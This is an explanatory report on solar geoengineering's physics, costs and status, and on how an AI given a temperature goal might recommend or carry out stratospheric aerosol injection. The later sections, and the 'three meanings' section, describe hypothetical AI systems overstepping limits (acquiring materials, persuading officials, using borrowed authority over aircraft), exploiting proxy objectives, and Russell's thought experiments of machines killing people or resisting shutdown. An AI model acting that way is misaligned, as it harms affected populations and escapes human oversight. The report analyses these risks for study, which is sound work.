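# AI-directed climate intervention: the risks of solar geoengineering and cloud seeding, and who could decide to deploy them

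## What the interventions are and where AI comes in

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back to space. The best-studied version would put tiny reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where they would act much like the haze from a large volcanic eruption. Nobody has tried it at a scale that could change the planet's temperature. Interest has grown because warming has continued. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, puts warming by 2025 at 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels, with around 2°C likely by 2050 on current emissions.

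Planetary cooling appears suited to AI because it has a measurable goal, lowering global temperature, and a comparatively cheap way to achieve it. An AI system asked to deal with climate change might therefore propose, start or run a cooling programme. This is a concern because people want more from a climate than a certain temperature.

### The Earth's energy balance

Clouds, airborne particles, gases and bright ground reflect about 30% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth back to space. The surface and the atmosphere absorb the rest, and the planet emits that energy as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases and clouds hold back much of the infrared. Only about 60% as much infrared escapes to space as the surface emits, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences. In a stable climate, incoming and outgoing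 energy roughly match.

Radiative forcing is how much something changes this balance, in watts per square metre. A positive forcing warms the planet and a negative one cools it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* by Allan, Arias and colleagues, written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Extra carbon dioxide traps infrared, so its forcing is positive, and the planet warms until it emits as much energy as it absorbs.

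The usual benchmark for relating forcing to temperature is a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's latest full assessment, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) put the forcing from a doubling at 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre. Their best estimate of the eventual warming is 3°C, with a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Dividing the forcing by the warming suggests that a steady negative forcing of about 1.3 watts per square metre would eventually lower the global average temperature by roughly 1°C. Because the true sensitivity is uncertain, anyone planning to cool the planet would not know in advance whether that degree required about 0.8 watts per square metre, as it would if a doubling causes 5°C of warming, or almost 2, if it causes 2°C.

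Forster and colleagues estimate that human emissions of greenhouse gases and their precursors had added 3.84 watts per square metre by 2019, close to the effect of doubling carbon dioxide alone. Sulphates and other aerosols (fine particles and droplets hanging in the air) offset part of this by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. In the same chapter, they attribute about half a degree of cooling to aerosols, with a wide margin of error. In this sense, industry has long been dimming the sun by accident, though its aerosols stay in the lower atmosphere and pollute the air.

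Temperature lags behind forcing because the oceans take time to warm or cool. The Royal Society reports that in climate models, about half of the full response to a sustained forcing occurs within ten years and about two-thirds after a hundred.

### The interventions

In *Planetary Power*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lazard (2026) adopts a World Climate Research Programme definition of geoengineering as "deliberate large-scale manipulations of the planetary environment" meant to counteract climate change. The term covers both reflecting sunlight and removing greenhouse gases. Cloud seeding usually falls outside it, but the table includes it because people often confuse it with the other interventions.

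| Intervention | What it changes | Area | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric aerosol injection | Particles high in the air reflect more sunlight | A hemisphere or the whole planet | One to two years after each release |
| Marine cloud brightening | Sea salt makes low ocean clouds whiter | Ocean near the sprayers, with some effects further off | Days or less |
| Cloud seeding | Added particles make existing clouds rain or snow | Local | Hours |
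| Space reflectors | Less sunlight reaches the Earth | The whole planet | As long as the reflectors stay in place |
| Carbon dioxide removal | The air holds less carbon dioxide | The whole planet | As long as the storage holds |

In stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), aircraft or balloons would release particles, or a gas that turns into particles, at altitudes above about 8 km near the poles and 20 km in the tropics. Most studies assume sulphur dioxide, which becomes reflective sulphate over about a month. The method is attractive because particles last a year or more in the stratosphere, long enough for winds to carry them around the globe, whereas rain and cloud clear them out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Material released at one site spreads across its own hemisphere in a few months but mostly stays there, unless the site lies near the equator. Large volcanic eruptions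 have a similar effect. The Royal Society notes that after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the global surface cooled by around 0.3°C at the peak of the effect, which lasted a few years. But an eruption is a single pulse, and the climate only partly responds before the haze clears, so the evidence on a programme lasting decades comes from models.

Marine cloud brightening works much lower down, in the first kilometre or so of air over the sea. Cloud droplets form on particles, so spraying in more salt particles of the right size divides the same water into more and smaller droplets, which reflect more sunlight. The droplets change within about ten minutes, and the salt is gone within days, so the sprayers would have to run nearly continuously. Ship exhaust sometimes has the same effect by accident, leaving bright tracks in the cloud (Talati, 2025, *The urgent need for research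 governance of solar geoengineering*). Scientists understand this method less well than SAI, largely because the cloud processes that matter are far smaller than the grid cells of a global climate model, which are often around 100 km across.

Space reflectors, which are mirrors or sunshades that would turn sunlight away before it reaches Earth, remain speculative. The Royal Society asked active researchers which techniques could cool the planet by 1°C. They rated stratospheric injection, marine cloud brightening and a related technique that brightens clear air over the sea clearly above all the others, including space reflectors. The poll recorded opinion, and the Society's briefing calls it "necessarily subjective".

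Carbon dioxide removal differs from all of these because it acts on the cause of warming. It takes the gas out of the air and stores it. To the extent that it works, it also reduces ocean acidification, which blocking sunlight cannot do. But it is slow, and Lazard describes current use as small compared with what the IPCC says the 1.5°C target would need.

Reflecting sunlight, by contrast, masks warming but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air. About a fifth of a pulse of carbon dioxide remains there a thousand years later, while the particles that offset it fall out within a year or two at most. Whoever began the cooling would have to keep replacing the particles, possibly for many decades or even centuries, and if they stopped abruptly, most of the masked warming would return quickly.

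### Why cloud seeding is weather modification

Cloud seeding and marine cloud brightening both put particles into clouds, so people confuse them. For example, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, Marcus lists cloud seeding in Switzerland among small outdoor solar geoengineering experiments, alongside a test of salt spray over the Great Barrier Reef.

Cloud brightening and cloud seeding have nearly opposite aims. Brightening is meant to produce many small droplets that stay in the air and reflect sunlight, and may even delay rain, while seeding is meant to bring the water down for uses such as farming or filling reservoirs. Low clouds cool the Earth while they last, so making one rain out would, if anything, slightly reduce that cooling.

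Cloud seeding differs from geoengineering in scale and duration. The climate responds to the energy balance of the whole globe over years, so changing the clouds over one district for a few hours has almost no effect on it. Lazard gives the much shorter time scale as the usual reason for treating weather modification separately, and the Royal Society excludes it as short-term and localised. A mistake in seeding can still hurt people nearby, but seeding cannot cool the planet, so an AI system that schedules seeding flights does not control the global climate.

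Marine cloud brightening can fall on either side of this line, depending on its scale. Dakota Gruener, who runs the research non-profit Reflective, said in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) that some methods make most sense as local tools, such as the Australian work on brightening clouds to protect coral. She named SAI as the leading candidate for global cooling. A few sprayers over a reef use the physics of solar geoengineering, but their reach is closer to that of weather modification. Fleets of sprayers working across whole ocean regions for years would be a climate intervention.

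### Where things stood at the end of 2026

As of 2026, no state, company or person had deployed technology to cool the planet. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., December 2026) starts from the position that the world has not decided whether to use the technology. One co-author helped found Stardust Solutions, a start-up developing reflective particles, and so has a reason to hope the world will use such technology. Gruener wrote in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (September 2026) that after six decades of papers nobody could say whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) responsibly.

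Outdoor tests have been tiny. According to POST, small experiments use between one kilogram and one ton of material, and some release nothing. Talati describes a test with roughly a kilogram of aerosol, far less than an aircraft emits on one flight. In 2014, Harvard researchers first proposed SCoPEx, a balloon experiment that would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate in the stratosphere. The project ended in March 2024 without a release. Also in 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team that was spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. For stratospheric methods, LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* counts only two completed outdoor experiments with aerosols since 2008, one in Russia and one in the UK.

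Commercial activity has made little difference so far. Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, reported releasing 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide. SilverLining, a non-profit cited by LatestLY, judged that amount too small to have any measurable effect on the climate. According to Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), the firm had 13 months of cash left by December 2026. Stardust has raised far more money, and IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned its first outdoor experiments as early as April.

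People have become more willing to discuss the subject. More than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days in October 2026 to discuss deliberate climate intervention, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A modest amount of public money has followed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is to support five small outdoor experiments, though the British government says it opposes deployment and has no plans for it. POST estimates that research on solar radiation modification received around $340 million worldwide between 2007 and 2025.

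Almost everything scientists can say about the effects of solar geoengineering comes from computer models, with some support from observations of volcanic eruptions and ship exhaust. The models consistently predict that it would lower the global average temperature. They are much less reliable at predicting how rainfall would change in a given region.

### Three meanings of "AI-directed"

AI-directed climate intervention can mean that an AI recommends an intervention, sets the dose of one that people have already chosen, or brings one about itself. The evidence on these three cases differs so much that we can learn little about one from findings about another.

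An AI system could recommend an intervention, for example if a ministry or a company asks it what to do about global warming and it proposes spraying particles into the stratosphere. People still decide, but much depends on how they put the question. Lazard observes that assessments frequently define success for SRM as limiting or reversing the rise in global average temperature. This is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. SAI does very well by that measure, since it could begin to lower temperatures within months, but it does nothing directly about ocean acidity and might make one country's rainfall worse. Weighing these effects against each other requires value judgements that climate models can't provide. The case that an AI would lean towards SAI rests mostly on theory about how optimisers treat incomplete targets, though anyone can also ask an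 existing system what it would recommend.

Setting the dose is a narrower job that begins after people have decided to cool the planet and fixed a goal. The goal might be to hold warming at 1.5°C while emissions fall and carbon removal catches up, which the Royal Society calls peak-shaving. An algorithm then works out how much material to release and where, and revises the amounts as measurements come in. Researchers already do this inside climate models with a feedback controller, a rule that adjusts an action according to the gap between a measured and a desired value. A household thermostat is one example, and the simplest versions need no AI in the modern sense. The evidence is most developed for this use, but all of it comes from simulations. The real atmosphere would be harder to steer, because natural swings in the climate are so large that confidently detecting the effect on surface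 temperature might take decades.

Nobody has deliberately cooled the planet, so there is no example of an AI system doing it. Such a system might order materials and hire contractors, persuade officials to act, or use authority over aircraft that someone had given it for another purpose. Research on solar geoengineering offers little direct help in assessing these possibilities. Talati, for example, mentions AI only as a warning about technology that develops faster than the rules governing it. The argument has to draw on what deployment would cost, who could carry it out, and how AI agents behave in other settings, and each step adds uncertainty. The system would also face a physical obstacle, because the effect of a single release fades within a year or two. It would have to keep suppliers, aircraft and crews working for as long as the cooling was to last.

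## How stratospheric particles cool the planet, and what it costs

Sulphur dioxide cools the planet only after it turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, because the gas itself reflects very little sunlight. The cooling from each tonne of gas depends on how large the droplets grow and how long they stay in the stratosphere. Scientists understand these steps in outline, but climate models' estimates of the gas needed to cool the world by 1°C still differ by about a factor of two. Engineers have estimated the cost of delivering each tonne in more detail, but the lowest estimates assume aircraft that nobody has built.

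### From gas to droplets

An aircraft would release sulphur dioxide above the tropopause, the boundary between the stratosphere and the weather below it. Reflective's *Aerosol Size Distribution* describes what would happen next. The gas mixes with the air in the aircraft's wake, and winds stretch and fold the plume until it thins out. Meanwhile, the sulphur dioxide reacts with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, and becomes sulphuric acid. Each acid molecule either condenses onto an existing droplet or collides with another acid molecule, which may start a new droplet. Droplets that collide can merge, a process called coagulation. Gravity slowly pulls the droplets down, the larger ones faster.

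The droplets scatter some sunlight back to space. They also absorb a little infrared, which warms the stratosphere and cancels part of the cooling. Winds slowly carry the droplets towards the poles until they sink into the lower atmosphere, typically after 12 to 18 months, according to Roberts.

Droplets scatter sunlight best when they are about as wide as its wavelength. *On Nucleation Pathways and Particle Size Distribution Evolutions* puts the most effective size at 200 to 300 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Reflective calculates that increasing the radius from 350 to 500 nanometres would roughly halve the cooling from each tonne, because the same mass of acid in larger droplets reflects less light and falls out sooner. Releasing sulphuric acid directly would give operators more control over droplet size but would be harder to engineer.

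### Height and latitude

If the gas enters the air too low, the haze does not last. *Impacts of hemispheric solar geoengineering on tropical cyclone frequency* simulated volcanic eruptions that released the same amount of sulphur dioxide at different heights and latitudes. When the gas was released at 11 to 15 km, most of it stayed below the tropopause and the haze faded much sooner. At 16 to 23 km, the haze lasted longer but remained mainly in one hemisphere. Only releases at 23 to 28 km, at the equator or 15° north, spread the haze roughly evenly between the hemispheres.

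Aircraft would struggle to fly that high, so most recent plans release gas on both sides of the equator instead. In *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024) simulated releases at 15° and 30° north and south, at an altitude of about 21.5 km. Longitude matters little because winds quickly carry the gas around the globe. But a haze much thicker in one hemisphere than the other could shift tropical rainfall.

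### Why each added tonne cools less

In an already hazy stratosphere, more of the new acid condenses onto existing droplets, and the droplets collide more often. They grow beyond the most effective size, so doubling the gas less than doubles the cooling.

How quickly the cooling per tonne falls as releases grow depends on how a model represents the droplets. Most climate models use a modal scheme, which describes all the droplets with a few broad size groups. A sectional scheme sorts them into many narrow size ranges, which takes far more computing. *Uncertainties of SAI efficiency and impacts* (Tilmes and colleagues, 2026) compares the two schemes in one climate model, with everything else kept the same, for releases of 5 and 25 million tonnes of sulphur a year (10 and 50 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide). The choice of scheme changed the results by up to a factor of two. With the sectional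 scheme, more of the mass ended up in large droplets, and the cooling per tonne fell at the higher release rate. Most projections may therefore overstate how much a large programme would cool the planet.

Starting later would also require more sulphur dioxide. Brody and colleagues compared simulated programmes that began in 2035 and 2045 and aimed for the same temperature. By the last decade of the simulation, surface temperatures had converged, but the later programme still needed about 20% more sulphur dioxide a year because the Earth had absorbed extra heat during the delay.

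### What Pinatubo does and doesn't tell us

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo was a natural test of this process, putting roughly 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The Royal Society puts the cooling at about 0.3°C, so the figure of nearly one degree in Columbia Climate School's *How Hard Is It to Dim the Sun?* (2025) is probably too high.

The eruption is good evidence that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the surface, but a poorer guide to how much cooling a continuous programme would produce. A haze maintained for decades would give the oceans time to cool, so each year's sulphur would cool the surface more than the eruption suggests. But continuous injection also adds gas to an existing haze, which makes the droplets larger and less effective. An eruption also throws up ash and spreads its gas over a much larger area at once than an aircraft would.

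The droplet sizes that satellites measured after Pinatubo erupted overlap with those in simulations of continuous injection. Reflective treats this as only limited reassurance. Modellers have few large eruptions to learn from and have often adjusted their models to match this one, so a good match partly reflects those adjustments.

### How much gas one degree would take

Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* compares four climate models in which injections at 30° north and south hold warming at 1.5°C. Decades into the programme, each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year lowers the global temperature by 0.10 to 0.12°C. The models appear to agree closely, but Reflective shows that this is largely a coincidence by splitting the result into two parts:

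*cooling per million tonnes = haze thickness per million tonnes × cooling per unit of haze thickness*

Haze thickness here means optical depth, a measure of how much light the haze scatters or absorbs. Across the four models, the first part ranges from 0.008 to 0.014 and the second from 8.0 to 12.9°C. The models that produced the thickest haze also had the climates that responded least to it, so the differences mostly cancelled out. There is little physical reason for the differences to cancel, because the first part depends on winds and droplets and the second mainly on how sensitive the climate is.

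Reflective therefore combined each model's value for the first part with every model's value for the second, which gave 16 results. Without the top and bottom tenths, these range from 0.07 to 0.17°C of cooling per million tonnes a year. Cooling the planet by 1°C would then take about 6 to 14 million tonnes a year, with the upper end approaching the equivalent of one Pinatubo eruption every year.

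The real uncertainty may be larger still, because all four models use similar modal schemes and their grid cells are far too coarse to represent an aircraft plume. Reflective considers it "not improbable" that droplets would grow larger than 500 nanometres, which would reduce the cooling to roughly half the four-model average. Yu, Luo and Nair (2026) compared 14 models and also found a large spread in the forcing per tonne of sulphur.

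### What experiments could settle

In January 2026, Reflective (2026) launched an Uncertainty Database that lists what researchers would need to know before anyone could make an informed decision about SAI. It covers how the aerosol evolves, how the climate and the wider Earth system respond, and engineering. Reflective scores each of nearly two dozen questions by how uncertain the answer is and how much it matters to the decision. Droplet size gets a medium score for uncertainty and a high one for relevance.

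Reflective has since turned the list into a research plan, the *SAI Research Roadmap*. It begins with two to three years of mainly modelling and laboratory work. In the small outdoor experiments that follow, aircraft would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide per flight and track the droplets for days to weeks. A later experiment would release roughly 25,000 tonnes in a season, possibly for several years in a row, to see how the haze spreads and how long it lasts. At 0.07 to 0.17°C per million tonnes, even this larger release would cool the planet by less than 0.005°C.

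According to Reflective's *Methodology*, the whole sequence would take 10 to 22 years and cost about $370 million to $1.36 billion. Researchers would move from one phase to the next only if the evidence met criteria set in advance. Reflective estimates that the small experiments could reduce the uncertainty in cooling per tonne by about a quarter, and the large one by at most two-thirds. It based these estimates on comparisons between models and assumed the experiments would succeed. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because measuring the haze precisely would not show how strongly the climate responds to it.

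### Getting it up there

For *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, Smith and Wagner (2018) asked aircraft, engine and rocket makers what could carry sulphur to about 20 km. They found that no existing aircraft could do this at a reasonable cost. Airliners and military transports cannot fly that high even with extensive modifications. Business jets reach about 16 km, and fighters can reach 18 km in a record-setting climb but cannot stay there. NASA's high-altitude research aircraft can stay that high, but they carry only about a tonne.

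| Method | Estimated cost per tonne | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New high-altitude tanker | $1,400 | Nobody has built it |
| Modernised naval-style gun | $19,000 | Must carry sulphur dioxide rather than lighter sulphur |
| Balloons | About $40,000 | Must carry sulphur dioxide rather than lighter sulphur |
| NASA's ER-2 aircraft | $50,000 | Carries about one tonne |
| Falcon Heavy rocket | $71,000 | Price assumes a 95% discount for the lower altitude |

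Smith and Wagner's proposed tanker would weigh about as much as a large single-aisle airliner but have twice the wing area and four engines instead of two, because the air at 20 km is thin. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board. Each tonne of sulphur makes two tonnes of sulphur dioxide, so the plane would lift half the weight it would if it carried the gas itself. A flight would last around five hours and release gas for only one of them.

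In the first year of their programme, eight aircraft would make about 4,000 flights and release 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, enough to cool the planet by 0.02°C. By the fifteenth year, 95 aircraft would make about 60,000 flights, or 165 a day, and the cooling would reach 0.3°C. Developing the aircraft would take seven years and cost around $2.35 billion. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) argue in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* that only the United States and China could carry out injection at scale over other countries' objections.

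A cruder alternative is to inject the particles near the poles. Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft* that the stratosphere begins lower there, so existing large jets could reach it. The injections would be much less efficient, so the same global cooling would bring more side effects. More of the cooling would also occur near the poles than in the tropics. But such a programme could start sooner, and more countries could attempt it.

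### The price of a degree

People who call SAI cheap often have in mind Smith and Wagner's average of $2.25 billion a year, which covers a programme that takes 15 years to reach 0.3°C of cooling. In the fifteenth year, the programme costs $4.1 billion, or nearly $14 billion per degree.

*The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith, 2020) extended the analysis to the end of the century and estimated a cost of about $18 billion a year, in 2020 dollars, for each degree of warming avoided. The total depends heavily on how much cooling people want and how much greenhouse gas they emit. Across the paper's scenarios, the cost for the year 2100 varies by a factor of ten, though the cost per degree changes little.

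Uncertainty about the physics affects these figures more than aircraft prices do. Smith and Wagner assume that each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year cools the planet by 0.1°C. If the true value is within Reflective's range, each degree of cooling would cost between $8 billion and $20 billion a year at their estimate of $1,400 a tonne. Doubling the aircraft's development budget raises their cost per tonne by only 7%, and doubling the price of fuel raises it by 26%.

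Other analysts are less confident that costs would stay low. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* warns that published estimates are few and tend to be optimistic, and calculates that a forcing of minus 2 watts per square metre could cost up to $100 billion a year. That forcing would eventually cool the planet by about 1.5°C, so the upper estimate is around $65 billion a year per degree. Flying higher does not seem to lower the cost. Physics World reports that Smith and colleagues examined five ways of reaching 25 km, where the particles cool more effectively, and found that the cheapest would cost about $71 billion a year per degree.

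### Materials and supply

Sulphur accounts for only 3% of Smith and Wagner's operating budget, at an assumed $80 a tonne before transport. That price now looks low. Hands (2026), in *Dire Straits*, an editorial in the trade magazine *Sulphur*, reported a forecast of sharply rising prices after a conflict disrupted supplies. Maslin and colleagues (2022) expect a longer-term shortage, because most industrial sulphur comes from refining oil and gas, and supply will fall as the world burns less fossil fuel. Even so, if sulphur and its transport cost ten times as much, the cost of delivering a tonne of sulphur dioxide would rise by only about a third. Higher sulphur prices could do more damage elsewhere, because fertiliser makers depend on sulphuric acid and food could become more expensive.

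Materials other than sulphur have their own problems. Some researchers favour solid particles because they might heat the stratosphere less or do less harm to ozone, and Stardust is developing its own particle. A 2025 study by Miranda Hack, V. Faye McNeill and colleagues, described by Columbia Climate School, examined whether the proposed minerals would be available in the quantities needed. It found that there is not enough diamond, and that demand for cubic zirconia or rutile titania, a form of titanium dioxide, would strain supplies and push up prices. Calcium carbonate and alumina are plentiful, but like the other minerals they tend to clump when ground finely enough, and the clumps reflect less sunlight. The study relies on calculations and economic modelling rather than trials in the stratosphere. It gives reason to doubt that a better particle would be easy to deploy, but less reason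 to doubt the cost estimates for sulphur.

### What the direct cost leaves out

The direct cost covers aircraft, fuel, crews and material. It does not include measuring the effects, which would require satellites, instruments and scientists for as long as the programme lasted. Smith and Wagner mention a rough allowance of $3 billion a year for this monitoring, based on the entire budget of the US government's global change research programme. Adding it would raise their average annual cost from $2.25 billion to $5.25 billion.

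Legal Planet's *Don't Believe Everything That You Read* (2018), a response to press coverage of Smith and Wagner's paper, objects that the relevant costs go beyond deployment. If the cooling reduced rainfall or damaged the ozone layer, people who had no part in the programme could suffer losses not included in its budget. Compensating them could cost more than the flights, although nobody has a reliable estimate.

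Annual figures also make a long commitment look cheap. By Smith's estimate, offsetting one degree of warming for fifty years would cost about $900 billion in 2020 dollars.

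## Why a system told to stop global warming might choose to dim the sun

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the action with the highest score. If the score counts only global mean temperature, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is very hard to beat because it produces so much cooling per dollar. The score leaves out rainfall, ocean acidity and the danger of stopping SAI suddenly, so making any of these worse does not lower it.

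Economists have come closest to testing this argument, by building models that optimise climate policy and include stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) as an option.

### What the goal leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how AI systems might cause accidents, describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. More generally, a goal that covers only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the others, so a system pursuing that goal might cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

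Someone who tells a system to lower global temperature has in effect written:

*score = cooling + (0 × rainfall) + (0 × ocean acidity) + (0 × risk of a sudden stop)*

A temperature score would also leave out many other effects. For example, *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) examines whether the haze would reduce the output of solar panels, which would change how much renewable capacity a country needs. The score would not count any lost solar power, even if it led a country to burn more gas.

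*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also gives a reason to expect the neglected effects to be harmful on average. The present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so disturbing it is more likely to do harm than good. This argument applies well to rainfall, because farmers choose crops and engineers build reservoirs for the rain they are used to. It applies less well to the climate as a whole, because carbon dioxide is already disturbing it. A system instructed to leave things as they are could not determine from that instruction whether SAI would disturb the climate or repair it.

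A system could make this choice without malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term specification failure for cases where a system does its task well but the criterion leaves out important consequences. It separates these from failures of learning and execution. For example, if an SAI programme dried out a farming region, the goal might have ignored rainfall, or it might have included rainfall but the climate model predicted it wrongly. Rewriting the goal would help only in the first case.

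### When a bad goal becomes a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the argument into mathematical form. Their agent knows how its environment works and picks the plan that scores highest on its designer's proxy objective. They define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold set between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best expected result from an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to anything people want.

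Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed goal that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Preventing this would require the designer to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The danger comes from the agent's competence. In their example of an agent that writes software for an electricity grid, random changes would do little damage, because the agent would need considerable skill even to get its code accepted. Similarly, a weak system told to cool the planet might only write a poor report, while a strong one might design a programme that works. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

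The proof has limited bearing on SAI because it assumes a knowledge of the environment that nobody has of the stratosphere. A moderate programme might also leave people better off than unchecked warming would, in which case it would not be a catastrophe. The proof is more relevant to an extreme version of the goal, such as "lower global temperature". That goal sets no minimum, so a system with money to spare would keep cooling the planet long after people wanted it to stop.

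Marklund and colleagues write that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign. They also report that researchers disagree considerably about how likely people are to build an AI that pursues goals at odds with their own.

### Russell's climate examples

The best-known climate examples come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his Reith Lectures for the BBC and a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, he imagined asking a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine finds a catalytic reaction that does this very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people die over several hours.

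Russell doubts that more careful wording would solve the problem. If a designer tells the system to protect the oxygen, it may choose a reaction that poisons the fish, and if the designer adds the fish to the instructions, the seaweed may still be lost. Human assistants rarely need a list of everything to protect, because they know that they don't know everything their employer cares about, so they ask.

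His other example, which Wells quotes in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, is a very intelligent climate control system given the task of returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all humans. If its designers forbid killing, it might persuade people to have fewer children until nobody is left.

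These are thought experiments, and Russell does not claim that such a catalyst exists. Neither machine would choose SAI, because neither has temperature as its goal. A machine that did choose it would be a less far-fetched danger than Russell's, because it would not have to invent anything and engineers have already estimated the method's cost.

Russell's one example from outside the laboratory is social media. In a New York Times article, he argued that algorithms built to maximise clicks had manipulated people's preferences, with disastrous effects on democracy (Russell, 2019). He was more cautious in the World Economic Forum interview, where he said that the companies keep the relevant data to themselves and that the evidence available to outsiders was suggestive but not conclusive.

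Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about the goal. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes an "assistance game", a mathematical model in which a person knows what they want and a machine has to serve those wishes without knowing them in advance, learning from what the person does and says. Under the model's assumptions, the machine has no incentive to stop people switching it off, and it generally avoids changing features of the world whose value it does not know. Such a machine would have good reason to ask people before dimming the sun.

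It is unclear whom the machine should ask about SAI. Russell lists as an unsolved problem how a machine should make decisions that affect more than one person, and SAI would affect everyone. Even a machine that had learned one government's wishes perfectly could impose them on a neighboring country.

### What $20 billion a year would buy

Suppose a system has $20 billion a year for ten years and a single instruction, to lower global temperature. If it spent the money on carbon dioxide removal at $100 a tonne, an optimistic price for permanent storage, the $200 billion would remove 2 billion tonnes. The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so this would cool it by about 0.0009°C. Spending the same money on emissions cuts at $10 a tonne would prevent only about 0.009°C of warming.

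SAI would produce far more cooling than carbon removal for the same money. At Smith and Wagner's estimate of $1,400 a tonne, $20 billion a year pays for about 14 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide annually. Using Reflective's range for the cooling per tonne, that would cool the planet by 1 to 2.4°C. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* cites an estimate of 2°C for 20 million tonnes, which implies about 1.4°C for 14 million. Even the lowest figure, 1°C, is about a thousand times the cooling from removal. If SAI costs $65 billion or $70 billion a year per degree, as some analysts calculate, the same budget still buys about 0.3°C. To achieve one degree by removal at $100 a tonne, the system would have to spend $20 billion a year for about 11,000 years.

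This calculation assumes that a full fleet of aircraft is ready on the first day and that the oceans adjust at once. A system with a strict deadline would achieve much less than a degree of cooling. But even the first year of flights in Smith and Wagner's programme would cool the planet by 0.02°C, about twenty times as much as a decade of removal.

The measurement date matters more. Once the money runs out, the haze clears within a year or two, while the carbon stays in storage. A century later, removal is still cooling the planet by 0.0009°C and SAI by almost nothing. A system scored on the temperature then would choose removal, even with the same budget and physics. If the system is scored on cooling added up over time, SAI still leads, but by a factor of eleven instead of a thousand. SAI's ten years at 1°C make 10 degree-years, while removal's thousand years at 0.0009°C make 0.9.

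| What the score measures | Carbon removal | SAI | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling while the money lasts | 0.0009°C | About 1°C | SAI |
| Cooling a century after the money runs out | 0.0009°C | Almost none | Removal |
| Degree-years of cooling over a thousand years | 0.9 | 10 | SAI |
| Carbon dioxide taken out of the air | 2 billion tonnes | None directly | Removal |
| Cooling minus the harm done | Small gain | Depends on the harm | Depends on the weights |

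Adding ocean acidity to a temperature goal does little to change the ranking. SAI doesn't address acidity, and removing 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide helps very little, because that is less than three weeks of the world's current emissions. Rainfall and the risk of a sudden stop affect the ranking more, because both count against SAI.

As an invented example, suppose one degree of cooling scores 100 points. Removal then scores 0.09 for temperature, and if its benefit to the oceans scores ten times as much, its total is about 1 point. Suppose also that SAI's changes to rainfall subtract 30 points and that a sudden stop would subtract 500. With a 5% chance of a sudden stop, SAI scores 100 − 30 − 25 = 45 and easily beats removal. At 15%, its score falls to 100 − 30 − 75 = −5, below removal's. The two options tie at about 14%.

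Removal achieves so little with this budget that the system would choose it only if the harms from SAI cancelled nearly all of SAI's benefit. A broader goal therefore would not necessarily change the system's choice. That choice depends on how much weight someone gives to a failed monsoon and how likely they think a sudden stop is.

### What happened when economists built the optimiser

Economists have made this kind of comparison for years. Many of them use DICE, a model that links economic growth, emissions, temperature and the damage from warming. DICE searches for the climate policy that gives people the highest total welfare over time, which is a broader goal than limiting temperature. SAI sometimes scores well on that measure.

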